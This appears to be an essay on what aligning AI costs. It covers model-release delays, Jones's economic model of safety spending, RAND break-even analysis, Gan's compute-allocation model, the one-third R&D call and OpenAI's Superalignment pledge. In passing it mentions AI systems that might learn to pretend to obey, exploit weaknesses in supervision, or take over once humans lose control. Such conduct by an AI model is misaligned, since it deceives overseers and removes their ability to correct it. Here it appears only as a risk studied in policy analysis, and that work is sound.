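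Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). With four new models a year, Anthropic's researchers would have to work with an older model for a total of eight weeks a year. The better models become at AI research, the more this would slow the researchers down.

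Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic probably lost less than six weeks to OpenAI, because OpenAI had slowed down as well. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that on the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman wrote that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. OpenAI had been worse off in August, when Anthropic said that it saw no need to slow down.

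Some readers doubted that the delays cost anything. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training one set of models and would now use the compute to train them further, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would lose the company its credibility for very little gain, and that an employee would probably expose it. 刘 quotes similar suspicions about OpenAI, including that "safety" could become a convenient explanation for training runs that go badly.

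I find no way for an outsider to settle this.

Measuring a delay requires comparing what a company did with what it would otherwise have done, which only its internal schedules show. The announcements are decent evidence that the companies changed their plans, but much weaker evidence of how many weeks they lost.

### Methods for present models

All these figures are the costs of methods that companies chose for the models they had. InstructGPT's training relied on contractors who could read two answers and tell which was better. This works for summaries and simple questions, but not for work that people can't judge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their work on existing systems did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones. They expect human feedback to be a building block of later methods, in which case its cost would be only part of the total.

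The training behind the 1.8 percent figure did not fully align InstructGPT in 2022. The model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When the researchers instructed it to be as biased and offensive as possible, its text scored an average of 0.40 on an automatic toxicity rating, against 0.29 for GPT-3. They left teaching the model to refuse such requests for later work, and the compute figure doesn't include it.

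Published costs probably also overrepresent cheap methods. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax. A method that doubled the cost of a model would then rarely reach a commercial system, where its cost could be measured. A list of costs from systems on the market can show that some alignment methods are cheap, but it is likely to leave out the expensive ones.

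Delays have a similar limitation when a company picks their length in advance, because the number partly reflects how much time the company thinks it can spare. The AI2040 roadmap gives a leading company 1 to 12 months, which it describes as insufficient, and six weeks is near the bottom of that range. A delay that ends only when a condition is met would be more informative. Beaumont reports that in September OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The length of such a pause measures how long the company needed to meet its own standard for one generation of models, though that standard may be too low for the next.

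## Economic models of how much to spend

Some economists estimate how much would be worth spending on new alignment methods, which the cost of past methods doesn't show. They put a value on avoiding a catastrophe, assume how far money or compute reduces the risk, and calculate the best amount to spend. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but nobody has measured the inputs, and modest changes to them can move the result from a sizable part of the national economy to zero.

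### The price of a 1 percent risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the figure of about $10 million per life saved that American government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure is a way of pricing small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life.

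If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Economists call this amount a person's willingness to pay. It is more than a year of American GDP, which is about $85,000 per person. Spread over two decades, it is $5,000 a year, which Jones rounds to 5 percent of GDP, though it is closer to 6 percent.

Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid the disease, though he grants that nobody has shown 4 percent was the right amount. For AI, he treats a 1 percent risk of human extinction as conservative, because a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

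The calculation counts only people alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue more generally in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They prefer this argument to one based on the value of future generations. They argue that the latter also implies that people today should accept extreme sacrifices, and that a democratic government can't base its policy on such a 

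demand.

### Jones's model

Even a very large willingness to pay doesn't justify spending money that has no effect on the risk. Jones therefore writes the risk as a function δ(*x*), which falls as each person spends more on safety, *x*. A person divides an income *y* between *x* and consumption *c*, and chooses the *x* that maximizes

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) β*V*

Here u(*c*) is the benefit of consuming now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life if there is no catastrophe, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. At the best *x*, the last dollar does as much good in safety as it would in consumption:

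u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) β*V*

Jones rearranges this condition to give *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of life)

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so $10 million becomes about 180, because the average American consumes $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

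The full model needs a specific shape for the risk:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*Nx*)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises, where *N* people each spend *x*. Since α is hard to picture, Jones replaces it with ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent a year's GDP on safety. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and any catastrophe would come in ten years. Jones wrote in slides from August 2025 that spending a year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

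The published baseline estimate is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. The table shows how the estimate changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Premise changed | Best spending (percent of GDP a year) | Remaining risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only 20 percent of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
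| A year's GDP eliminates 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Spending peaks when safety work is moderately effective. If it works very well, a smaller amount removes most of the risk and there is little reason to go on. If it works poorly, people do better to keep their money. According to Jones, the best amount is zero when

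ξ × *T* × (willingness to pay) < 1

where *T* is the number of years until the catastrophe and willingness to pay is in years of income. In the baseline the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If ξ were 0.1 instead of 0.5, it would be 0.6, and the model would recommend spending nothing at all. The same happens if only a tenth of the risk is removable.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values for the uncertain premises, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of runs and zero in 33 percent. Raising the upper end of the initial risk range to 10 percent increased the average to 20.7 percent.

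In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones put the best amount to spend at 1 percent of American GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year. He said he couldn't give an exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

### A problem with the units

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the simple calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years uses up 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 per person even at $56,000 a year. That spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person, far less than people would be paying for it.

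The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones treats a ten-year period as one unit of time, so a year's GDP is a tenth of a unit of income. But he enters the value of life as 180, its value in years of consumption, when it should be 18 in ten-year units.

With 18 in place of 180, the same equations put the best baseline spending at zero. Spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above roughly 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the best amount is 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and at 10 percent it is 15.8 percent, the figure Jones published for a risk of 1 percent. The quick estimate of 1.8 percent has the same problem and, spread over ten years, comes to 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $56 billion. The averages from the random runs would also fall.

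So the case for very large spending holds for someone who accepts the median risk in the researchers' survey. If the risk is 1 percent, the case holds only if spending a year's GDP on safety work would eliminate more than about 80 percent of the removable risk, rather than the 50 percent Jones assumes.

That requirement isn't absurd, since a year's GDP, $31 trillion, is an enormous sum for a field of research, and the first few billion might do far more good per dollar than the model's smooth curve allows. But whether it holds depends on how productive safety research is, which the value of a life doesn't help to settle.

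### Break-even analysis

Because the productivity of safety research is so uncertain, one can instead use break-even analysis to work out how productive it would have to be to justify its cost. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, applies this method to a $10 billion national program. According to a discussion page about the study, Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), the analysis tests whether such an investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. In October 2025, RAND had published a more general report on what must be true for measures against AI risks to justify their costs.

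A simple version of the calculation can use Jones's value of $10 million per life, though these are not RAND's own assumptions. Spread across about 340 million Americans, $10 billion is about $29 each. The program therefore breaks even if it lowers each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 3 in a million.

In Jones's baseline, the first $10 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in a million, so the program would fail the test. If the initial risk is 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the same spending lowers it by between 5 and 6 in a million, and the program passes easily. To pass, spending of $100 billion, which Jones calls "straightforward to justify" in his slides, would have to lower the risk by about 3 in 100,000.

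The program could also pay for itself without preventing any catastrophe. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), describes plausible AI accidents and disruptions costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Preventing ten incidents of $1 billion each would cover the $10 billion. Reliability research might well prevent that many without reducing the risk of extinction, so a program could break even this way without paying for much alignment.

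Break-even analysis is easier to check than Jones's model because it requires one judgment at a time. Its weakness is that people have no good intuition for 3 in a million. Those who find that number obviously achievable have about as little evidence as those who find it obviously unrealistic.

### Who gives up the compute

Several recent proposals would move compute from capabilities research to safety. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) whether a single laboratory should take the extra compute from capabilities research or from customers.

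The laboratory in the model initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. If it keeps this split, it needs 18 months to get from an AI that can automate programming to one that outperforms the best human experts. The probability that humans permanently lose control of AI during those months is 75 percent.

At any moment, the danger per month is

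λ = [h(*F*) + k(*F*)*Ḟ*] e^(−*S*)

where *F* is how capable the AI is and *Ḟ* is how fast it is improving. The first term, h, is the danger of having a system of that capability around for another month. The second, k, is the danger of each step up in capability, however long the step takes. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and it reduces both. Adding up λ over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

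Taking compute from customers does not change the pace of development, but it temporarily reduces the service they get. Taking it from capabilities research slows development by about three days for each percentage point. This gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability, but it also exposes the laboratory to the danger at each level for longer. In the baseline, a point taken from capabilities research removes 25 percent more hazard overall than a point taken from customers. It also makes customers wait longer for the best models and for the compute that the laboratory will free when it finishes developing them.

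Gan measures both options by the services customers lose, and allows a loss of 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the 18 months. If customers give up compute at a constant rate, the share used for safety research rises from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. Starting with more than a third of all compute in safety research and reducing it step by step lowers the probability to 51 percent for the same loss of services. Early research helps more because the knowledge it produces protects against everything that comes later. Early models are also weaker, so customers lose less by going without them.

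If the initial probability is 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, the cumulative hazard falls by the same proportion, about 49 percent.

Whether customers alone should give up compute for alignment depends on how much of the compute freed when development ends can go to them. If all of it can go to them at once, they gain from finishing early, so taking compute from them does less harm than taking it from capabilities research. If none of it can, delay does them little harm, and capabilities research should give up some compute too. The threshold is a customer share of 63.5 percent after development ends.

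That threshold is sensitive to the model's inputs. It rises with the loss of services that the regulator allows, because each further percentage point lost hurts customers more than the last. It also rises with the starting share of capabilities research. Above a starting share of about 64 percent, capabilities research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every freed chip. Gan points out that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Some of that spending served free users, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

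### What Gan assumes

Gan says the numbers aren't estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Gan chose the starting split of compute, the tenfold rise in research speed over the period, the rule that half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the 11.5 percent loss of services. The model calculates how to get the most safety out of a given sacrifice, but not how much to spend.

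The productivity of safety research is the most important of these inputs. The AI Futures Project judged that a stricter safety regime would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, and sets the productivity of that research to match. At that setting, a year of safety work at 5 percent of compute removes about 64 percent of all later danger, so extra safety compute is bound to look useful in the model.

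Gan also assumes in the baseline that the danger ends when development does, perhaps because an AI that is still under control at that point can help align its successors. If the danger instead continues after development ends, a constant plan with the same loss of services leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99.25 percent.

One finding is less sensitive to such guesses. Gan tried 13 versions of how safety research might work and looked for a fixed split that would do reasonably well in all of them. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also advance capabilities, not knowing the right version in advance raised risk by at most 0.28 percentage points. In the other three, it could raise risk by several points. A regulator might therefore learn more from finding out which safety projects also make models more capable than from measuring how productive safety research is.

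### Comparing the premises

Jones and Gan disagree about almost everything that matters for the answer.

| Premise | Jones's baseline | Gan's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability of catastrophe | 1 percent | 75 percent |
| Value of a life | $10 million | None; the cost is in lost customer services |
| Productivity of safety work | A year's GDP removes 25 percent of the risk | A year at 5 percent of one laboratory's compute removes 64 percent of later danger |
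| Amount to spend | Calculated | Set in advance |

With a risk as high as Gan's, the value assigned to a life hardly matters. Lowering the probability of death from 75 to 51 percent would be worth $2.4 million per person at Jones's value of a life. If each life were worth only $100,000, the reduction would still be worth $24,000 per person, probably much more than anyone would lose from 18 months of reduced AI services. At a 1 percent risk, however, halving the value of a life can change whether a program is worth funding.

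The gap in productivity is even wider. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to accounts Gan cites. At that rate, 5 percent is about $1.1 billion a year. In Jones's baseline, a smaller proportional effect takes $31 trillion, nearly 30,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because it leaves out salaries and because Gan's laboratory gets half of its safety learning without dedicated compute, but no plausible correction would close the gap. The two premises reflect different beliefs about whether alignment is a tractable research problem, and neither economist has data to decide between them.

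### Willingness to pay and the alignment tax

In Jones's baseline, people would be willing to pay 60 percent of one year's income, or nearly $19 trillion for the United States, to remove all of the removable risk. This is less per person than the $100,000 in the simple calculation, mainly because only half of the risk is removable and people will be ten years older when it arrives. On these premises, a program that costs more than $19 trillion isn't worth it, however well it works, and a cheaper one is worth it only if it removes enough of the risk.

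The alignment tax depends on what engineers have to do to make a system safe, which the $19 trillion willingness to pay does not take into account. People would pay a great deal for an antibiotic that saves their life, but it may cost only a few dollars. Suppose that 1 percent of a year's GDP, $310 billion, were enough to eliminate 99 percent of the removable risk. The best total spending in Jones's model, with the units corrected, would then be about $380 billion, a fiftieth of the willingness to pay. Doubling the value of a life would double the willingness to pay to about $38 trillion but raise the best spending only to about $430 billion.

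The tax could also exceed the limit. If alignment cost $40 trillion, Jones's baseline would imply that people should accept the risk, because Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI. A government might prefer not to build the system, but the model doesn't include that option.

The limit is also not a forecast of what companies will pay, because a company that pays to lower the risk bears the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Jones described this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory reasons that slowing down alone would change little. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and spending the revenue on safety research.

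## Calls for a fixed share of AI research and development

The best-known demand on AI companies is that they spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. The scientists who made it did not explain why they chose a third. Jones and Gan, by contrast, calculate their figures from stated premises, so a reader can change a premise and see how the answer changes.

### The one-third call

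In October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on big technology firms and public funding bodies to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on "ensuring safety and ethical use" in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. The authors included three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and a Nobel laureate (Insurance Journal, 2023). The demand takes up one sentence of the seven-page paper, which is mostly about the risks of advanced AI and how governments should regulate it.

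That sentence directly follows a list of five research problems. More capable systems are better at exploiting weaknesses in how people supervise and test them. AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Nobody understands their inner workings well. Developers sometimes discover a model's abilities only after releasing it. Future systems might learn to pretend to obey. Bengio and colleagues argued that making AI more capable was unlikely to solve some of these problems by itself.

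They also argued that the need was urgent. Far more money was going into making AI powerful than into making it safe. AI might outperform people in many critical fields within that decade or the next, and society had taken decades to confront climate change.

The journal *Science* published a revised version in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues kept the same fraction of the AI R&D budget, but now listed nine problems in two groups. The first group is about making AI systems safe, and includes a new item on reducing bias and representing the values of the many populations that AI will affect. The second is about governing AI and limiting the damage when safety measures fail. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, methods of assessing risk, and defenses against threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. They also added an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications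 concern safety, and argued that developers who don't know how to make their systems safe must either take the risk or fall behind competitors who will.

The one-third share covers much more than alignment. A company could count its work on bias toward that share, or its work on tools that help others defend against hackers. If alignment received half of the share, it would get about 17 percent of the R&D budget.

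Neither version contains a calculation that leads to one third. The reasons in them support spending more than companies did at the time, but they would support a tenth or a half equally well. The closest to a justification is the remark that a third would be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". If the other two thirds went to capabilities research, it would get twice as much as safety. Funding would be equal if each got half the budget, or if each got a third and the rest went to other work. I think the authors wanted something close to parity and settled on a round number.

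Participants in the first International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in England in October 2023, also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety. They asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion. This isn't independent support for the one-third figure, because the four scientists who convened the meeting (Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang) all co-wrote the paper.

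One advantage of a fraction over a fixed sum is that it keeps up with growing budgets. Bengio and colleagues note that Alphabet, Google's parent company, held $113.8 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2022. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-4 at $50 million, and Sam Altman said that the whole process had cost more than $100 million. Bengio and colleagues conclude that companies could soon afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. A fixed safety budget would be tiny compared with the cost of such a run.

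It is much less clear whether safety research has to grow at the same rate, and a constant one-third share does not fit either Leike's or Cotton-Barratt's account. Leike says most of the effort to align InstructGPT did not depend on the size of the model, and Cotton-Barratt expects the necessary investment to rise to a peak and then fall.

### Shares of compute in the 2026 proposals

By 2026, the most detailed proposals were about compute instead of money, and were meant mainly to slow AI development. More than 1,000 employees of frontier laboratories had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace that development. A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, with proposals the team had worked out in "the better part of a week".

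One proposal would require each company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent to do safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project offers these percentages as examples and doesn't derive them. It wants the government to measure how fast models improve and adjust the minimums accordingly. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if a company in effect spent all of it on capabilities. It would rise to perhaps 25 percent once the rules seemed to work. The group is confident that strict limits would be good once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen fall between 2027 and 2030. They recommend trying a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent before AI reaches that point.

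The plan's 25 percent for safety is a share of all compute, including what goes to customers. Only 30 percent of compute is left for R&D of any kind, so safety gets 83 percent of R&D compute, well above one-third. The remaining 5 points go to capabilities research, which makes the safety overhead on that research 500 percent, ten times the 50 percent that the one-third call implies.

Most of the slowdown comes from the customer minimum. In Gan's baseline, the speed of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of its share of compute. Cutting that share from 50 to 5 percent would therefore reduce the speed to about 32 percent of what it would have been at the same date and level of capability. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would also advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which would raise the speed to about 45 percent.

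In November, two members of the group proposed limiting capabilities research directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would have companies disclose how they use their compute, subject to independent audit, and then move compute from capabilities research to customers, safety research and other uses. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a stricter, more durable policy.

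The table compares the proposals. For the one-third call, it uses the laboratory from Gan's model as a starting point. The last two rows are an example from Larsen and Dean, in which most of the remaining compute either runs software that checks for misuse or sits idle. Their category of research outside capabilities includes somewhat more than safety research.

| Allocation | Customers (percent of all compute) | Safety or other non-capabilities research | Capabilities research | Safety's part of R&D compute (percent) |
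|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's starting laboratory | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9 |
| One third of R&D, with capabilities research giving up the compute | 45 | 18 | 37 | 33 |
| One third of R&D, with customers giving up the compute | 25 | 25 | 50 | 33 |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 70 | 25 | 5 | 83 |
| Larsen and Dean's example, before | 19 | 4 | 64 | 6 |
| Larsen and Dean's example, after | 51 | 11 | 19 | 37 |

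In Larsen and Dean's example, safety research gets 11 percent of total compute, which is close to one third of R&D compute. Two of the other rows give safety 25 percent of all compute, but capabilities research gets ten times as much in one as in the other. A minimum share for safety does little to determine the speed of development unless it comes with a limit on capabilities research or a minimum share for customers.

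### Twenty-five percent and the cost of nuclear plants

On November 19, 2026, ptd (2026) made a smaller demand in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asking companies to promise a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability published by the research group Epoch AI. The share would rise as models became more capable. Unlike the other proposals, this one includes a derivation of its numbers.

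ptd bases the 25 percent figure on nuclear power, writing that safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, and takes the midpoint. One of the two sources summarizes what reactor vendors told a European partnership on small reactors.

ptd derives the 205 by comparing the damage from two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, at $700 billion, and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack, GPT-6 Astra, scored 169. In the past, each 5-point rise on the index corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks that models can complete, so ptd assumes that 5 points also double the danger. Going from $4.5 billion, the midpoint of the Binance range, to $700 billion takes about 7.3 doublings,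 or 36 points, and 169 + 36 = 205.

ptd calls the 5-point assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and the result is very sensitive to it. If the danger doubled every 10 points, the same calculation would give 242. If it doubled every 2.5 points, it would give 187. The AI Futures Project's model puts an AI that outperforms the best human experts at about 210, so the first of these thresholds would come far too late to be useful. The starting point is also a single attack, and attacks are a form of misuse, which better alignment might not have prevented.

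The nuclear analogy is weak too, mainly because the money buys something different. A nuclear plant's safety budget pays for safeguards such as containment buildings and backup cooling, which engineers already know how to build. Alignment researchers are still looking for a method that works on systems smarter than they are, and the cost of applying a known solution is a poor guide to the cost of finding one. Monitoring is a closer counterpart to a containment building. OpenAI's monitoring overhead of about 20 percent equals about 17 percent of the combined cost of the monitored work and the monitoring, not far below the nuclear figure.

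The nuclear percentage also results from regulation, whereas ptd would use it as a target. Regulators require a plant to withstand certain accidents, and the builder pays whatever that costs. A simpler reactor that cools itself without pumps might need less spending on safety equipment and still be safer. If AI companies copied the percentage without an equivalent standard, they would spend the money without any assurance that their systems were safe.

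The shares are also measured against different totals. Capital cost excludes the operators and inspectors who keep a plant safe for decades, while a share of compute doesn't count researchers' salaries. Chernobyl's damage was also limited, whereas Bengio and colleagues worry about outcomes as bad as human extinction. If the safety share should grow with the worst possible damage, a quarter is probably too little for AI.

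ptd agrees that 25 percent at 205 is "obviously, not enough", and defends it as something companies might accept and that could set a precedent for stricter rules. This is a better argument than the analogy. What the nuclear figure does show is that an industry can operate with safety costs of this size, though high construction costs have also held nuclear power back.

The timing is harder to defend. A model at 205 would be one doubling away from 210 by ptd's conversion. In Gan's model, safety research does the most good when done early. The model also assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the absolute amount, so researchers learn as much from a quarter of a small early stock as from a quarter of a much larger later one. Someone who thinks safety research mostly needs very large experiments, or help from very capable AI, would have less reason to start early.

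### Objections to fixed shares

A company could meet any of these targets and still build a dangerous system. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this and would ideally have the government limit the risk directly. Outside experts with access to each company would estimate the risk it poses, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below, for example, a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

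The group still recommends starting with shares of compute because auditors can count compute, whereas risk estimates depend on the assessors' judgment. Companies would lobby the assessors, and a government could use their estimates to punish a company it disliked. The recommendation seems right to me for the near future, since nobody has yet shown that assessors can estimate such risks even to within a factor of several.

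Another weakness the group points out is that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI can help with the research. A government could tighten the limits as models improve, but it would need the reliable measurements of capability that the group wants it to develop.

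Probably the most serious practical problem is that a company under pressure to reach a quota can relabel capabilities research as safety research, and the new label will often be partly accurate. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, but that distinguishing safety research from capabilities research is harder.

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of these arguments by requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety compute, an idea it credits to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would then mainly check that the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for.

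Companies won't want to use their best code in experiments they have to publish, which could make the research less relevant to their actual models. The group would allow exceptions, for instance for code that reveals a model's architecture. Companies could use any of these exceptions to hide capabilities research, so auditors would have to make sure that any progress on capabilities was still disclosed.

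Under a cap on capabilities research, the burden is instead to show that work doesn't count as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and very hard to evade. They don't recommend this definition, because companies would have no compute left for improving safety or giving the public access to models. But in doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up development. Larsen and Dean similarly count anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

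Under these definitions, the training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT would probably be capabilities research, since it made the model more useful to customers, but under the one-third call a company could plausibly count it as safety. A laboratory that does most of its alignment work this way could report spending well over a third of its R&D budget on safety under the one-third call and close to nothing under the stricter definitions. Gan finds that committing to a fixed share in advance can be costly when work improves both safety and capabilities.

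Some people object that safety research lacks researchers and good ideas more than it lacks money. The alignment team in *AI 2027*, for example, has plenty of compute but about ten experienced people. A laboratory that raised safety's share of compute from 5 to 25 percent overnight would have five times as much for each safety researcher, and might waste a lot of it.

This is a good argument against a sudden increase but a weaker one against a gradual increase, which gives companies time to hire. Under the AI Futures Project's rules, a company could also donate the compute to outside nonprofits. Some safety work, such as monitoring, can use a lot of compute without many people. Bengio and colleagues also address public funders, who can pay to train new researchers. But if good ideas are scarce, the limit on capabilities research may matter more than the minimum for safety, because it gives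 the few people with them more time.

The last difficulty is that a company that adopts a large share alone may fall behind its competitors, and a national law may leave a country's companies behind foreign ones. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped entirely, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. It therefore thinks the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close.

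Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap would also use up about a year. China wouldn't necessarily catch up in that time, because American companies would slow down rather than stop. But there is little room for error, and both estimates come from the same small group.

### Responses from companies and governments

No leading AI company or major public funder appears to have adopted the one-third target. The declaration that governments signed at the 2023 summit in Britain set no share for safety. OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of its compute three months before the call, so its pledge was not a response to it. Three years later, ptd was still asking for a first commitment at 25 percent. Larsen and Dean's plan began with companies disclosing what share they already spend.

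The AI Futures Project believes the US government could, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow down, although it grants that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. A commenter on its blog is more doubtful about the law, writing that no existing statute explicitly mentions the allocation of compute, so the government would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court has ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize peacetime tariffs, which makes it a doubtful basis for another unusual use. According to the commenter, nobody has ever used such a statute to control the pace of a technology's development.

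The European Union has gone further than the United States, but without setting a number. Its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks appropriate resources, including staff, money and compute. The appropriate amount depends on the risks of the company's models, so the obligation can grow with those risks, unlike a fixed third. But it is also much harder to enforce, because regulators have no agreed figure to compare a company's budget with.

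## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Many people remember the pledge as a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, but a fifth of what the company had by the end of 2025 would have been roughly ten times the promised amount. The team that led the research lasted ten months and, according to people who knew its work, got only a small part of what was promised.

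### What OpenAI promised

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, pledged that over the next four years the company would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to aligning superintelligence.

The words "secured to date" exclude any capacity that OpenAI arranged after July 2023. The four years end in July 2027, and the announcement sets no earlier milestones. The pledge's purpose is also narrower than safety in general. Leike and Sutskever wrote that the new team, called Superalignment, would work in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with misuse, bias and economic disruption.

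The compute was for Leike and Sutskever's plan to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human researcher, run it on "vast amounts of compute", and use it to align more capable systems step by step. They expected OpenAI's method at the time, training with human feedback, to fail for systems that people can't reliably supervise.

To align this automated researcher, the team first needed a training method for tasks people find hard to evaluate. It would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and would study how a model applies what it learned from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. It would then check the trained model by automatically searching its behavior and internal workings for problems. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

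Leike and Sutskever aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. They called this "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success. They required a solution to come with evidence that would convince other researchers in machine learning and safety.

The plan would probably need most of its compute late, because running many copies of an automated researcher is useful only once someone has built one that works, and nobody had in 2023. Starting with a small share of compute and increasing it over time could therefore have been a sensible way to use the 20 percent, but the announcement doesn't describe such a schedule.

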